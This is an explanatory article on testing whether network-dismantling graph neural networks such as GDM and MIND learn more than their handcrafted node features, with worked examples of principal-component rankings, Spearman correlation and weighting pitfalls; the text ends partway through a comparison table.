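# Testing whether a learned model does more than re-rank its handcrafted input features

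## What it means to learn more than the input features

Many machine-learning models rank things using a short list of quantities that people defined in advance. In network science, many such models rank the nodes of a network (people in a social network, say, or stations on a railway) by importance. The model's input for each node is the number of links it has and a few other measures of its position. But the number of links can rank the nodes without any training, and so can any simple formula that combines it with the other measures. The question is whether training adds anything to those formulas.

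In *Machine learning dismantling and early-warning signals of disintegration in complex systems*, Grassia, De Domenico and Mangioni (2021) presented GDM (Graph Dismantling with Machine learning) as a way to find the nodes whose removal breaks a network apart. They reported that the trained model identifies "higher-order topological patterns" and outperforms rules designed by people. In *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs*, Tian, Ferraro and colleagues (2025) correlated GDM's ranking with one computed from its inputs by a fixed rule, and argued that GDM is biased towards those inputs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "more than its features" can mean at least three different things.

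### Features, scores and rankings

A handcrafted feature is a quantity that people define and compute for each item, and an item's features together form a row of numbers. A model gives each item a number called a score, and sorting the items by score produces the model's ranking. A heuristic ranking orders the items by applying a fixed rule to their features, without a trained model.

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Most of what follows uses an example with eight nodes, A to H. A, B, C and D all link to one another, and a tail of single links runs from D to E to F to G to H.

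Three features describe each node:

- The degree is the number of edges at the node.
- The k-core number comes from peeling the graph. Delete every node with fewer than k neighbours, and keep deleting until none remains. A node's k-core number is the largest k for which it survives.
- The local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of the node's neighbours that link to each other. D has four neighbours and so six pairs, of which three link up, which gives 0.5. A node with a single neighbour gets 0 by convention.

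| Node | Degree | k-core number | Clustering coefficient | Sum of neighbours' degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 11 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

E, F and G have the same values for all three features and differ only in the last column, which is not a feature.

### The dismantling task

Network dismantling means choosing which nodes to remove, and in what order, so that the network breaks apart fastest. Health authorities with few vaccines face a version of this problem, and so do police who want to break up a criminal group with few arrests. Researchers usually measure progress by the size of the largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes still joined by paths. Finding the fewest removals that shrink it to a given size is NP-hard, so every practical method for large networks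 is approximate.

To compare removal orders, Wandelt, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative analysis of approaches to network-dismantling*, used the measure

R = (1/N) × [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)],

where N is the number of nodes and s(Q) is the share of them in the largest connected component after Q removals. This is in essence the area under the curve of component size against removals, the dismantling AUC, and lower is better. (A classifier's AUC is a different measure, where higher is better.)

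Sorting the eight nodes by degree, with ties in alphabetical order, gives D, A, B, C, E, F, G, H. Removing D leaves the triangle A, B, C and the four-node tail. Removing A, B and C then leaves the tail intact, so the largest component stays at four nodes for three more steps before it falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The sizes add up to 22, so the AUC is 22/64, or 0.344. The order D, F, A, B, G, C, E, H gives a total of 14 and an AUC of 0.219, the lowest possible for this graph.

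Sorting by degree in this way gives a static ranking, calculated once on the intact network. An adaptive ranking repeats the calculation after each removal. On the eight-node network, adaptive degree has an AUC of 0.234, because F and G have the most links left once D and A are removed. Recounting links involves no learning, yet here it closes most of the gap between static degree and the best order. Adaptive degree also does better on real networks. In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 methods on 185 networks and found a median AUC of 0.108 for static degree and 0.089 for adaptive degree. (They stop measuring the area once the largest component falls to a tenth of the network, so these figures are not comparable with those for the toy network.) GDM's ranking is static, so comparing it with adaptive degree mixes the difference between learned and unlearned rankings with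 the difference between static and adaptive ones.

### How a graph neural network produces a score

GDM is a graph neural network, a neural network that computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. This is message passing. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) gives the general form of one round, which in words is

new vector of v = COMBINE(old vector of v, AGGREGATE(old vectors of v's neighbours)).

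Training determines the details of the two functions. In GDM, a node's starting vector is its row of features. After one round, the vector also depends on the features of the node's neighbours, and after k rounds it depends on the features of every node within k links. A last stage turns the final vector into a score between 0 and 1. If the starting vector holds only the degree and AGGREGATE is a plain sum, one round produces the values in the last column of the table, which are 6 for E, 4 for F and 3 for G.

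### Three claims

Someone who says that a model has learned more than its features may be claiming any of these:

(a) The model weights the features differently from some given fixed rule.

(b) The model combines the features non-linearly, or through interactions, so that how much one feature counts depends on the value of another.

(c) The model's score for an item depends on something outside that item's own features, such as its neighbours.

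Claim (a) is meaningful only once the rule is specified. Suppose the rule is to sort by degree, and a model learns the score "degree minus 1.5 times clustering coefficient". D scores 3.25, the tail nodes E, F and G each score 2, nodes A, B and C each score 1.5, and H scores 1. Most of the tail now ranks ahead of A, B and C, and the AUC drops from 0.344 to 0.266. The model would have learned something useful, but it would fit in a one-line formula.

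Grassia and colleagues used a graph of this same shape, a fully linked group with a tail, to check whether GDM merely removes nodes in order of degree. They had reason to check because, in an earlier toy graph with three hubs joined through a bridge, GDM removed the three hubs, as sorting by degree would also suggest. On the graph with the tail, GDM detached the tail first and outperformed the degree order, so it does not merely sort by degree. Claim (a) could still explain this result, because the clustering coefficient was among GDM's inputs and a weighted sum of two inputs is enough to move a tail ahead of a tight group.

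A ranking does not always show whether claim (b) is true. The formula "degree × (1 − clustering/2)" contains an interaction, because each link counts for less the more tightly the node's neighbours link up. It gives D a score of 3, the nodes E, F and G a score of 2, A, B and C a score of 1.5, and H a score of 1, which is the same ranking the weighted sum gave. Other rankings are possible only if (b) is true. For example, four nodes might cover every pairing of a low or high degree with a low or high clustering coefficient. Under any weighted sum, the scores of the low–low and high–high nodes add up to the same total as the scores of the two mixed nodes, so the low–low and high–high nodes cannot both rank above both mixed ones. A model that ranks them that way has combined the features non-linearly.

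GDM shows some evidence of (b). Grassia and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to its scores and found that the contributions changed along the ranking. In a network of software dependencies, the clustering coefficient accounted for up to 60% of the relative importance over the first 250 removals, after which the features contributed about equally. In a network of Brazilian corruption scandals, degree mattered most for the first nodes, and other features gained weight further down. A fixed weighted sum uses the same weights for every node, so this shift suggests (b). But GDM's scores also depend on the neighbours' features, which could produce a similar shift.

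Claim (c) cannot hold for a model whose only input for an item is that item's row of features, though (a) and (b) can. However deep the model is, it gives identical rows the same score. On the eight nodes it must therefore tie E, F and G, yet every best order removes D first and then F or G, never E. A ranking that keeps A, B and C in one block and E, F and G in another cannot get below an AUC of 0.266, which the weighted sum already reaches. A graph neural network can separate the tied nodes, placing F second and E near the end. The order D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H has an AUC of 0.234, and one round of message passing from degree provides enough information to produce it.

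A graph neural network can beat the degree order without using the neighbours. Grassia and colleagues trained versions of GDM whose only feature was a single measure, such as degree, and these outperformed removing nodes in order of that measure. Reweighting cannot explain this, because there is only one feature. The most likely explanation is that the models used the neighbours, but (b) remains possible. A model that ignored the neighbours and scored degree 2 above degree 3 would remove the nodes in the order D, E, F, G, A, B, C, H, with an AUC of 0.266, compared with 0.344 for the degree order.

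What counts as (c) also depends on the list of features, because (c) requires information that a node's row lacks. Adding the sum of neighbours' degrees to each node's row turns a case of (c) into a case of (a). GDM's inputs already include a statistic computed from the degrees in a node's neighbourhood, and a k-core number depends on much more of the graph than the node itself.

Message passing cannot recover all the information that handcrafted features can carry. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) explains that no message-passing network can tell apart graphs that look the same to 1-WL, a procedure that repeatedly relabels each node using its own label and its neighbours' labels. For example, in a graph made of one hexagon and two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so a graph neural network that starts from degree alone gives all twelve nodes the same score.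 The clustering coefficient does separate them, because it is 0 for nodes in the hexagon and 1 for nodes in the triangles.

### Why a non-linear score can leave the ranking unchanged

For many purposes, only the order matters. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* (2026) describes models trained to rank nodes by a measure that is slow to compute, such as how many shortest paths run through a node, rather than to reproduce its exact values. However, using rankings affects claim (b).

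Applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, because the higher of two scores stays higher. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^−(d−2)), a version of the S-shaped sigmoid that forms GDM's last step, turns degrees d of 4, 3, 2 and 1 into 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. The removal order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.344.

Adding layers need not change this, because a chain of increasing functions is itself increasing. A ten-layer network whose only input is degree can be strongly non-linear and still rank every node exactly as degree does. Likewise, passing a weighted sum of features through an increasing function leaves the ranking by that sum unchanged. Conversely, if a model ranks a finite set of items just as one feature does, ties included, then its scores on those items are an increasing function of that feature, whatever the architecture. So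 when degree is the only input, a sharply bent plot of score against degree is no evidence that the ranking contains anything new. For the ranking to differ, the plot must turn downwards somewhere, or nodes of equal degree must receive different scores.

The invariance applies only to rankings. Grassia and colleagues also sum GDM's scores over the removed nodes to estimate how close a network is to collapse, and a transformation that preserves the ranking could change that estimate considerably.

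### Why the answer matters

The plainest reason is computation. Among the simple signals that *PreGress* (2026) compared as untrained rankers, degree took the least computation and was among the best matches for two rankings that take more. Wandelt and colleagues found in 2018 that measures more than twenty years old were often still competitive at dismantling. In a later benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the 12 learning-based methods did not consistently beat the 18 others. Two of the strongest non-learning methods had median running times below two seconds, while one method that uses a language model to search for scoring programs took a median of 4,676 seconds and finished on 54.6% of the networks. Median AUC was 0.095 for GDM, 0.089 for adaptive degree and 0.086 for MIND, which Tian and colleagues built to work without handcrafted features. These medians cover only the networks each method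 completed (all of them for adaptive degree, 91.9% for GDM and 85.4% for MIND), so small differences among them mean little.

Trust also depends on whether the model has learned more than its input features. A health official can check a degree ranking by counting contacts, and can predict where it will go wrong. If a trained model's ranking matches a short formula, the official can check the formula instead.

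Tian and colleagues worry that handcrafted inputs pull a model towards features whose usefulness varies from one family of networks to another. A model that only re-ranks its features will fail on new data wherever those features do. But a model that goes beyond its features, and so satisfies claim (c), can also do worse as a result. On all the synthetic networks they tried, GDM did worse than adaptive degree, even though degree was one of its inputs. They suspect that what GDM learned through message passing fits its training networks too closely, though part of the deficit may simply come from GDM's static ranking.

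Claims of discovery need the most care. Grassia and colleagues say that GDM identifies patterns in a network's structure, and Tian and colleagues say that MIND can discover new node features that outperform known heuristics. Supporting such claims requires evidence of (c), or at least of a form of (b) that changes the ranking. Evidence of (a) alone supports the smaller finding that people had already picked useful features and training found better weights for them.

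## The principal-component test on network-dismantling models

In August 2025 Tian and colleagues correlated GDM's removal order with an order computed from its four input features without any training. They did the same for their own model, MIND, which has no handcrafted features. The test is relevant to claim (a) because the untrained order comes from one fixed weighted sum of the features. Their paper is mainly about MIND, and the comparison takes up one paragraph and two scatter plots. The final version appeared in March 2026 in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*.

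### How GDM learns

GDM learns from small networks with known best solutions. Grassia and colleagues generated networks of 25 nodes and searched each by brute force, removing each node alone, then every pair, and so on, until removing at least one group cut the largest connected component to about 18% of the network. A node's training label is the share of the successful groups of that size that contain it.

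Suppose the target for the eight-node network is a largest component of two nodes. Removing two nodes is not enough, but six groups of three nodes work. Each group contains D, one of A, B and C, and either F or G. D is in all six groups, so its label is 1. F and G get 1/2, A, B and C get 1/3, and E and H get 0. A model that reproduced these labels would remove F and G before A, B and C, whereas sorting by degree would not.

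The training networks came from three random generators. The Erdős–Rényi model links every pair of nodes with the same probability. The Barabási–Albert model and a static power-law model both produce a few nodes with very many links.

GDM has one to four graph attention layers, which average the vectors of a node and its neighbours using learned weights. An ordinary neural network then turns the result into a score. Grassia and colleagues tried many combinations of the number and size of layers and selected the versions that dismantled networks best, so "GDM" refers to a family of trained models.

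Each node's four initial features are its degree, its k-core number, its local clustering coefficient and a chi-square statistic that measures how unequal the degrees in its neighbourhood are. In the statistic's usual form, a neighbour of degree d contributes (d − m)²/m, where m is the neighbours' mean degree. E's neighbours have degrees 4 and 2, so m is 3 and the statistic is 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. It is 0 for F, whose neighbours both have degree 2, and 0.33 for G. The statistic therefore separates E, F and G, which the other three features leave tied.

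Grassia and colleagues chose a short list of features to keep computation low and speed up learning. They estimate that the computation needed for these features grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges. Tian and colleagues give a higher estimate because the clustering coefficient involves checking pairs of neighbours, and a hub with 1,000 neighbours has 499,500 pairs.

### How MIND learns

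In MIND, every node starts with the same vectors, filled with ones, so nodes initially differ only in their links. Standard graph attention cannot work with such inputs because its weights add up to 1 at each node, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many neighbours the node has. When Tian and colleagues put a standard attention layer into MIND, it failed to learn.

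MIND's attention weights vary between 0 and 1, and their sum is not fixed. The total a node receives can therefore grow with its number of neighbours, and Tian and colleagues show that MIND can compute degree in this way. The model runs six rounds of message passing and uses the vectors from every round to compute its score, because later rounds tend to make the nodes' vectors more alike. An artificial node receives messages from all the others and so summarises the whole network.

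MIND uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. Each action removes one node, and the reward is minus the share of the original nodes still in the largest connected component. The rewards for a complete dismantling add up to minus N times the dismantling AUC, so a higher total reward means a lower AUC. One part of the model chooses the next node, and another estimates how the rest of the dismantling will go. Training lasted eight million steps, each removing one node.

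The training set contained 10,000 synthetic networks of 100 to 200 nodes. Tian and colleagues generated them with the Erdős–Rényi model and two models that produce hubs, then swapped the ends of pairs of edges. These swaps leave every node's degree unchanged, but they can strengthen or weaken the division into communities, or make hubs link to each other more or less often. The best nodes to remove can therefore differ considerably between two networks with identical degrees, which should make a model less likely to rely on degree alone.

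### Why they compared GDM with its inputs

Tian and colleagues ran the test because GDM did worse than adaptive degree on synthetic networks, even though degree is one of GDM's inputs. They had compared the models on three kinds of network in three sizes, with ten networks of each. With MIND's average AUC set to 100, adaptive degree scored 106 and GDM 109, where lower is better. The gap was considerable on an Erdős–Rényi network of 1,000 nodes, and they used this network to investigate whether a bias towards the input features might be responsible.

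Nodes with similar starting features begin close together in the vector space, and Tian and colleagues argue that this biases the learned vectors. Handcrafted features would then help the model learn quickly but leave it with a ranking close to the one the features already implied.

### The steps of the test

1. Compute the four features for all 1,000 nodes and put them in a matrix X with 1,000 rows and 4 columns.
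2. Calculate XᵀX/N, where N is the number of nodes. This is a 4-by-4 matrix, and each entry is the average, over all nodes, of the product of two features.
3. Find the leading eigenvector w of that matrix. It consists of four weights, with squares adding up to 1, chosen to make the average squared value of the weighted sum as large as possible.
4. Give each node the score Xw, its weighted sum of features, and sort the nodes by score. This is the heuristic ranking.
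5. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the heuristic ranking and GDM's removal sequence, and do the same for MIND's.

Tian and colleagues call this principal component analysis. Strictly, w gives the first principal component only if each column of X has a mean of zero, and their formula does not centre or rescale the columns.

On the eight-node network, the procedure as written gives degree a weight of 0.75, the k-core number 0.64, the clustering coefficient 0.16 and the chi-square statistic 0.06. The resulting heuristic ranking, with ties in alphabetical order, is D (5.02), A, B and C (4.34 each), E (2.18), G (2.16), F (2.14) and H (1.39). Its AUC is 0.328, slightly better than the 0.344 for static degree.

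Spearman's correlation compares the positions of each node in two rankings. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (N × (N² − 1)).

Suppose a model learns the order D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H, which one round of message passing can produce. Compared with the heuristic ranking, F moves up five places, E moves down two, and A, B and C each move down one. The squared differences sum to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/504, or 0.62. The model's AUC would be 0.234, so a clearly better order can still correlate well with the features.

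### The result and the case for bias

The coefficient was 0.762 for GDM, which Tian and colleagues describe as a significant correlation, and 0.349 for MIND, which they describe as "weak to no correlation".

The coefficients are easier to picture as differences in position. If the sequences cover all 1,000 nodes, a node's position in GDM's order typically differs from its position in the heuristic ranking by about 200 places (root mean square), compared with about 330 for MIND and about 410 for two unrelated orders. GDM's order is clearly related to the features but far from a copy of the heuristic ranking. MIND's correlation can fairly be called "weak", but not "no correlation", because two unrelated orders of 1,000 nodes would rarely give a coefficient more than 0.1 away from zero.

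Tian and colleagues conclude from these results that GDM is biased towards its inputs, and that MIND does better because it has learned which nodes matter structurally "beyond the standard node heuristics". In a conference poster on the same work, *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Features*, Tian, Ferraro and colleagues write more bluntly that GDM's solution "resembles its un-trained input".

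There is a good case for this reading. The weights in the heuristic ranking come from the features alone, so none of its agreement with GDM can come from fitting the ranking to GDM's scores. GDM could also have used its message passing to depart much further from the features. MIND's result suggests that a good order on this network need not follow degree and the other features closely, since MIND had both the lower correlation and the lower AUC.

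However, the test gives much less support to the idea that this bias explains GDM's poor performance. Adaptive degree beat GDM on the same network using only the number of links, which is one of GDM's own features, so relying on handcrafted features cannot by itself explain the result. GDM also used the same four inputs on the 48 real networks that Tian and colleagues tried, and there it did better on average than adaptive degree. A bias towards those inputs would therefore have to be harmful on random networks but harmless, or even useful, on many real ones. This is possible, because a feature's usefulness varies between families of networks, but one correlation on one random network is not evidence for it.

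### What MIND's coefficient can show

MIND never received the four features, and its inputs were the same for every node. GDM's coefficient measures how closely a model's ranking follows a combination of its own inputs, while MIND's measures how closely the ranking of a model trained without those features follows the same combination. A low value for MIND therefore cannot show that its ranking is free of a bias towards its inputs.

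MIND could still serve as a control for GDM if the two models were otherwise alike. They differ in almost every respect that might affect a ranking:

| | GDM | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Four handcrafted features | Ones for every node |
| Training networks | 25 nodes | 100 to 200 nodes, with edges swapped for variety |
| Training objective | Match labels based on the smallest successful groups | Minimise the dismantling AUC |
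| Attention weights | Add up to 1 at each node | Vary independently |
| Scoring | Once, on the intact network | Again after each removal |

Any of these could contribute to the difference between 0.762 and 0.349. For example, GDM's training labels reward finding the right group of nodes but don't include the order within it, whereas MIND's rewards depend on the whole order. GDM also had to generalize from networks of 25 nodes to one of 1,000, a much larger jump than MIND's.

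The last row of the table may matter most, because the heuristic ranking is static too. On the eight-node network, static degree correlates with the heuristic ranking at 0.98 and adaptive degree at 0.69, though neither method involves learning. Adaptive ranking probably also explains some of the difference between MIND and the heuristic ranking. The correlation for adaptive degree on the 1,000-node network would help show how much, but Tian and colleagues gave coefficients only for GDM and MIND on that network, although they plotted adaptive degree's dismantling curve.

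A low correlation alone is not evidence of learning, because a random removal order would also have a coefficient near zero. The argument that MIND has learned something beyond the standard heuristics rests on its low AUC. The correlation shows only that MIND's removal order differs from one combination of four of those heuristics. The order might still be close to a different combination, or to a standard measure that is not on GDM's list.

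A cleaner experiment would be to train MIND twice, once with ones as its starting values and once with GDM's four features, keeping everything else unchanged. A higher correlation in the second version would be direct evidence that handcrafted inputs make a model's ranking more similar to those inputs. Tian and colleagues retrained MIND with changes to its attention mechanism, its use of earlier rounds and its training networks, but not to its starting values.

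### One random network

The 1,000 nodes make each coefficient fairly precise for this network and this pair of trained models. The test doesn't measure how much the coefficients would vary across other kinds of network or after retraining. GDM's many possible configurations add to the uncertainty.

An Erdős–Rényi network is also an unusual place to test these features, because its nodes differ only by chance and it has no communities or planned hubs. Tian and colleagues gave their Erdős–Rényi test networks an average degree of 4. A 1,000-node network of this kind has about 11 triangles (4³/6), so at most about 33 nodes have a nonzero clustering coefficient. The k-core number also varies little. Random networks this sparse normally have a 3-core but no 4-core, so it takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

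That leaves only degree and the chi-square statistic to separate the nodes finely. The chi-square statistic is a sum over neighbours, so it tends to increase with degree. The heuristic ranking on this network is therefore probably close to a ranking by degree. If so, GDM's 0.762 may reflect little more than a tendency to remove well-connected nodes early, and is weak evidence about how GDM uses the other three features.

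Those features could matter far more in real networks. Among the 185 that Yang and colleagues collected, average clustering ranges from nearly 0 to 0.94 and average degree from about 2 to 685. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2024), a review co-written by GDM's three creators, compared algorithms on a large set of real networks and found that the best one varied both between fields and within them. How closely GDM follows its features could easily vary as much. In a network with strong communities, the nodes that bridge them may have few links, so a model that had learned to find those nodes would depart from the degree order.

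Tian and colleagues had already run both models on 90 synthetic networks and 48 real ones, so a broader test would have required only calculating the heuristic ranking and two correlations for each network. Yang and colleagues have since run both models in their benchmark, but did not correlate the resulting orders with the input features. Their software converts every method's output into a removal sequence, the form the test requires, so it would be a convenient starting point for repeating the test on real networks.

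## Turning the features into one heuristic ranking

Anyone repeating the test on other networks has to decide how to combine the features, and that choice can change the result. On the eight-node network, Tian and colleagues' published procedure gave a correlation of 0.62 with the order D, F, A, B, C, G, E, H. Putting the same features on a common scale first raises the correlation with that order to 0.86.

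The first principal component is one of several ways to combine features without training. Statisticians also use it to build composite indices, which merge several statistics into one number to rank countries, districts or universities. People complain when an index ranks countries badly, so the literature on these indices is a useful guide to the method's faults.

### The procedure step by step

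1. Put the features in a matrix X, with one row per node and one column per feature. Drop any feature that has the same value for every node. It cannot affect the ranking, and step 3 would divide by zero.
2. Centre each column by subtracting its mean.
3. Scale each column by dividing it by its standard deviation. Call the result Z. Every column of Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Calculate R = ZᵀZ/N, where N is the number of nodes. This is the correlation matrix of the features.
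5. Find the leading eigenvector of R, the vector w of length 1 that satisfies Rw = λw for the largest possible λ.
6. Fix the sign of w by a rule chosen in advance, such as "degree has a positive weight".
7. Calculate the scores Zw and sort the nodes from highest to lowest.

Step 5 uses an eigenvector because the component has to maximise the variance of the scores Zw. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) give the derivation in *Principal component analysis*. The variance is wᵀRw, which could grow without limit if the weights were unbounded, so w must have length 1. Maximising the variance under that constraint gives Rw = λw, where λ is the variance of the scores. The variances of p standardised features add up to p, so the component accounts for a share λ/p of the total.

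### A six-node example

The six nodes below are a new example, separate from the eight-node network. Their feature values are invented to keep the arithmetic short, and no real graph would produce these exact values.

| Node | Degree | Clustering | Standardised degree | Standardised clustering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 | 1.51 | −0.62 | 1.51 |
| B | 7 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
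| C | 6 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.93 | 0.93 |
| D | 4 | 0.3 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.27 |
| E | 3 | 0.9 | −0.76 | 1.87 | −1.85 |
| F | 1 | 0 | −1.51 | −0.93 | −0.41 |

Degree has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.65, and clustering has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Multiplying each node's two standardised values and averaging the products over the six nodes gives a correlation of −0.14. The matrix R therefore has 1 in each diagonal entry and −0.14 in the other two.

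The leading eigenvector of the two features' correlation matrix is (0.71, −0.71), with λ = 1.14, so the first principal component accounts for 57% of the variance. A node's score is 0.71 times the difference between its standardised degree and its standardised clustering. The ranking is A, C, B, D, F, E.

### What happens without centring or scaling

Tian and colleagues' published formula uses XᵀX/N, with no centring or scaling, although they may have standardised the columns of X beforehand. Applied to the raw values of the six nodes, it gives degree a weight of almost 1 and clustering a weight of 0.04. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, E, F, the same as ranking by degree alone.

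Scaling makes most of the difference here. Degree ranges from 1 to 9 and clustering from 0 to 0.9, so nearly all the variation in the raw numbers comes from degree. Centring alone would change the weight of clustering from 0.04 to −0.02 and leave the ranking unchanged.

The imbalance depends on the units. If someone records clustering as a percentage, so that E has 90 instead of 0.9, the same formula gives clustering a weight of almost 1 and degree a weight of 0.07. The ranking becomes E, B, D, A, C, F, even though the nodes have not changed. *Seven confluence principles*, which compares 26 ways of assigning electric charge to the atoms in a molecule, illustrates the general point with three variables. Doubling one of them leaves the components of the correlation matrix unchanged but alters those of the covariance matrix, which comes from centring without scaling.

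A drawback of scaling is that it gives a feature that hardly varies the same variance as one that varies a lot. On a sparse random network like the one Tian and colleagues used, at most about 33 of the 1,000 nodes have a nonzero clustering coefficient. If those 33 had similar values, scaling would put each of them more than five standard deviations above the mean. Some of this variation is little more than chance, because a node with two neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 0 or 1 depending on whether a single edge joins those neighbours. *Global Ease of Living Index* (2025), which ranks major economies, notes that principal component analysis treats all variance as meaningful and does not separate signal from measurement error.

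Hubs cause a different problem by inflating the standard deviation of degree, which shrinks the standardised differences between other nodes. Suppose 999 nodes have about four links each, with a standard deviation of 2, and one hub links to all of them. The hub raises the standard deviation to about 31, so the gap between a node with 2 links and one with 10 falls from four standard deviations to a quarter of one. Taking the logarithm of degree before standardising reduces the problem and does not change how nodes rank on degree alone. Some index builders limit extreme values instead. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes an environmental index that sets every value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile.

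Centring matters more once the features are on similar scales. Dividing the six nodes' features by their standard deviations without subtracting the means gives degree a weight of 0.91 and clustering a weight of 0.43, and ranks the nodes A, B, E, C, D, F. Clustering now raises a node's score, though it correlates negatively with degree. If step 2 is left out and no feature takes negative values, every entry of the uncentred matrix is zero or positive. Such a matrix always has a leading eigenvector without negative weights, so the uncentred component can never give two features weights of opposite sign.

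All four of GDM's features are non-negative, so this limit applies to the formula as published. A model that learned to rank nodes by degree minus 1.5 times clustering would be using a fixed weighted sum of its features, but the heuristic could not reproduce that ranking. A simple reweighting could then look like a departure from the features in the test.

Uncentred analysis is a recognised method, which Jolliffe and Cadima describe as maximising the average squared score instead of the variance. In earlier work, they found that it often resembles the centred version more than one might expect. But the average squared score also depends on how far the features lie from zero, while only differences between nodes matter for a ranking.

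### Fixing the sign

If w satisfies the eigenvector equation, so does −w, and the scores have the same variance either way. Software returns one of the two more or less arbitrarily. The wrong choice reverses the ranking, so a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with the model becomes −0.7.

This can easily happen with real data. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component is a weighted average that represents overall size, but the large teeth are on the left of their plot. If scores increase from left to right, as on an ordinary axis, sorting from highest to lowest would put the smallest teeth first. The OECD handbook analyses a United Nations index of technological achievement with eight indicators for 23 countries. On the first component, internet use has a loading (its correlation with the component) of −0.92, electricity −0.91, telephones −0.76 and schooling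 −0.74. Ranking by this component would put the least connected countries at the top.

Reversing the signs solves that problem, but it gives technology exports a negative weight, because they had a positive loading (0.35) while the other seven indicators had negative ones. Exporting more technology therefore lowers a country's score. *Design and validation of an index to measure development in rural areas* (2021) cites such negative weights as a reason to distrust purely statistical weighting.

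A rule such as "make the weights add up to a positive number" fails on the six nodes because the two weights sum to zero. Using one feature as an anchor for the sign works better. Degree is the natural anchor for dismantling, as long as its weight is not close to zero. The anchor should be chosen before any comparison with the model, because flipping the sign afterwards could turn disagreement into apparent agreement.

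### How one value can overturn the ranking

If A's clustering coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the correlation between the features moves from −0.14 to 0.02. The leading eigenvector becomes (0.71, 0.71), so high clustering now raises a node's score instead of lowering it. The ranking changes from A, C, B, D, F, E to A, B, E, D, C, F. Node E rises from last place to third and C drops from second to fifth, though neither node's features have changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.43.

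The reason is that two standardised features always receive weights of equal size. If the weights are a and b and the correlation is r, the variance of the score is

a² + b² + 2abr = 1 + 2abr,

because a² + b² must equal 1. The product ab is largest when a and b are both 0.71 and smallest when one of them is 0.71 and the other −0.71. A positive r therefore makes the component a plain sum of the features, and a negative r makes it a plain difference. The only thing the data decide is the sign. With r = 0, which happens here when A's clustering is 0.275, every choice of weights gives the same variance and no component is first. As *Seven confluence principles* explains, when two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally good.

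If the first principal component explains a low share of the variance, that is some evidence that it is a poor basis for the ranking. For two standardised features, this share equals (1 + |r|)/2, where r is their correlation, so it cannot fall below 50%. It was 57% before the change and 51% after it, so in both cases the first component did not explain much more variance than the second.

With three or more features, the sizes of the weights can differ too, but the component is still unstable when the two largest eigenvalues are close. Resampling can check for this instability. The OECD handbook draws 1,000 random samples of 23 countries, with replacement, and recalculates the eigenvalues each time to see how much they vary. The same can be done with the nodes of a network, recording the weights as well. If the weight of clustering is positive in half of the samples and negative in the other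 half, the data do not determine the heuristic ranking. The check is only rough for networks, because it treats nodes as independent when linked nodes have related features.

### What varies most may not matter most

A component is calculated without reference to the task, so the same feature matrix would produce the same heuristic ranking whether the aim was to break up the network, spread a message through it or find its oldest members.

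In the eight-node network, standardising all four of GDM's features gives a component with weights of 0.55 for degree, 0.61 for the k-core number, 0.57 for clustering and −0.02 for the chi-square statistic. Clustering gets a large positive weight because A, B and C, which link closely to each other, also have high k-core numbers and fairly high degrees. But removing such a node does little damage, since its neighbours remain linked without it. The component's dismantling AUC is 0.313, worse than the 0.266 from subtracting clustering from degree. It ranks D only just ahead of A, B and C, with a score of 1.63 against 1.62.

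The small negative weight of the chi-square statistic also decides the order of nodes E, F and G, which have the same values for the other features. The published procedure ordered them E, G, F, and the standardised one reverses that order. The reversal accounts for the whole rise in the correlation from 0.62 to 0.86, so the stronger agreement comes from a weight that is barely different from zero.

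The first component also favours features that repeat each other. If a matrix contains degree, an exact copy of degree and an unrelated feature, then after standardisation the two copies have weights of 0.71 each and the unrelated feature has a weight of 0. Near-copies are common in networks, where many measures of position rise with the number of links. The OECD handbook lists this as a weakness of the method, which minimises the contribution of indicators that do not move with the others. For dismantling, a feature that moves independently of degree may be the most useful, since it could pick out a bridge with few links.

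Composite indices often use several components instead of one, which reduces this problem. The handbook says that the weights then correct for overlapping information and do not measure an indicator's theoretical importance. The weights from a single component don't measure theoretical importance either, but they also fail to correct for overlapping information, as the copied degree column shows.

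The method is still useful, and it works best when the features are several imperfect measurements of one underlying quantity. For the fossil teeth, all nine measurements have weights of the same sign on the first component, which accounts for 78.8% of the variance, so "size" is a sensible name for it. A network's features might behave in this way if they all measured how well connected a node is. *Chapter 6 Weights*, an online guide to weighting an index, also points out that the method reduces the risk of subjective bias from experts. An analyst who wants to show that a model follows its features cannot choose the component's weights to suit the argument, although they can still influence the weights through how they centre and scale the data.

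### Other fixed rules

Several other rules also need no training. Their rankings can differ considerably, as they do for the six nodes. Every rule in this table except degree alone and the first component ranks a node lower for having higher clustering.

| Rule | Ranking with A's clustering at 0.1 | Ranking with A's clustering at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree alone | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |
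| First component, standardised | A, C, B, D, F, E | A, B, E, D, C, F |
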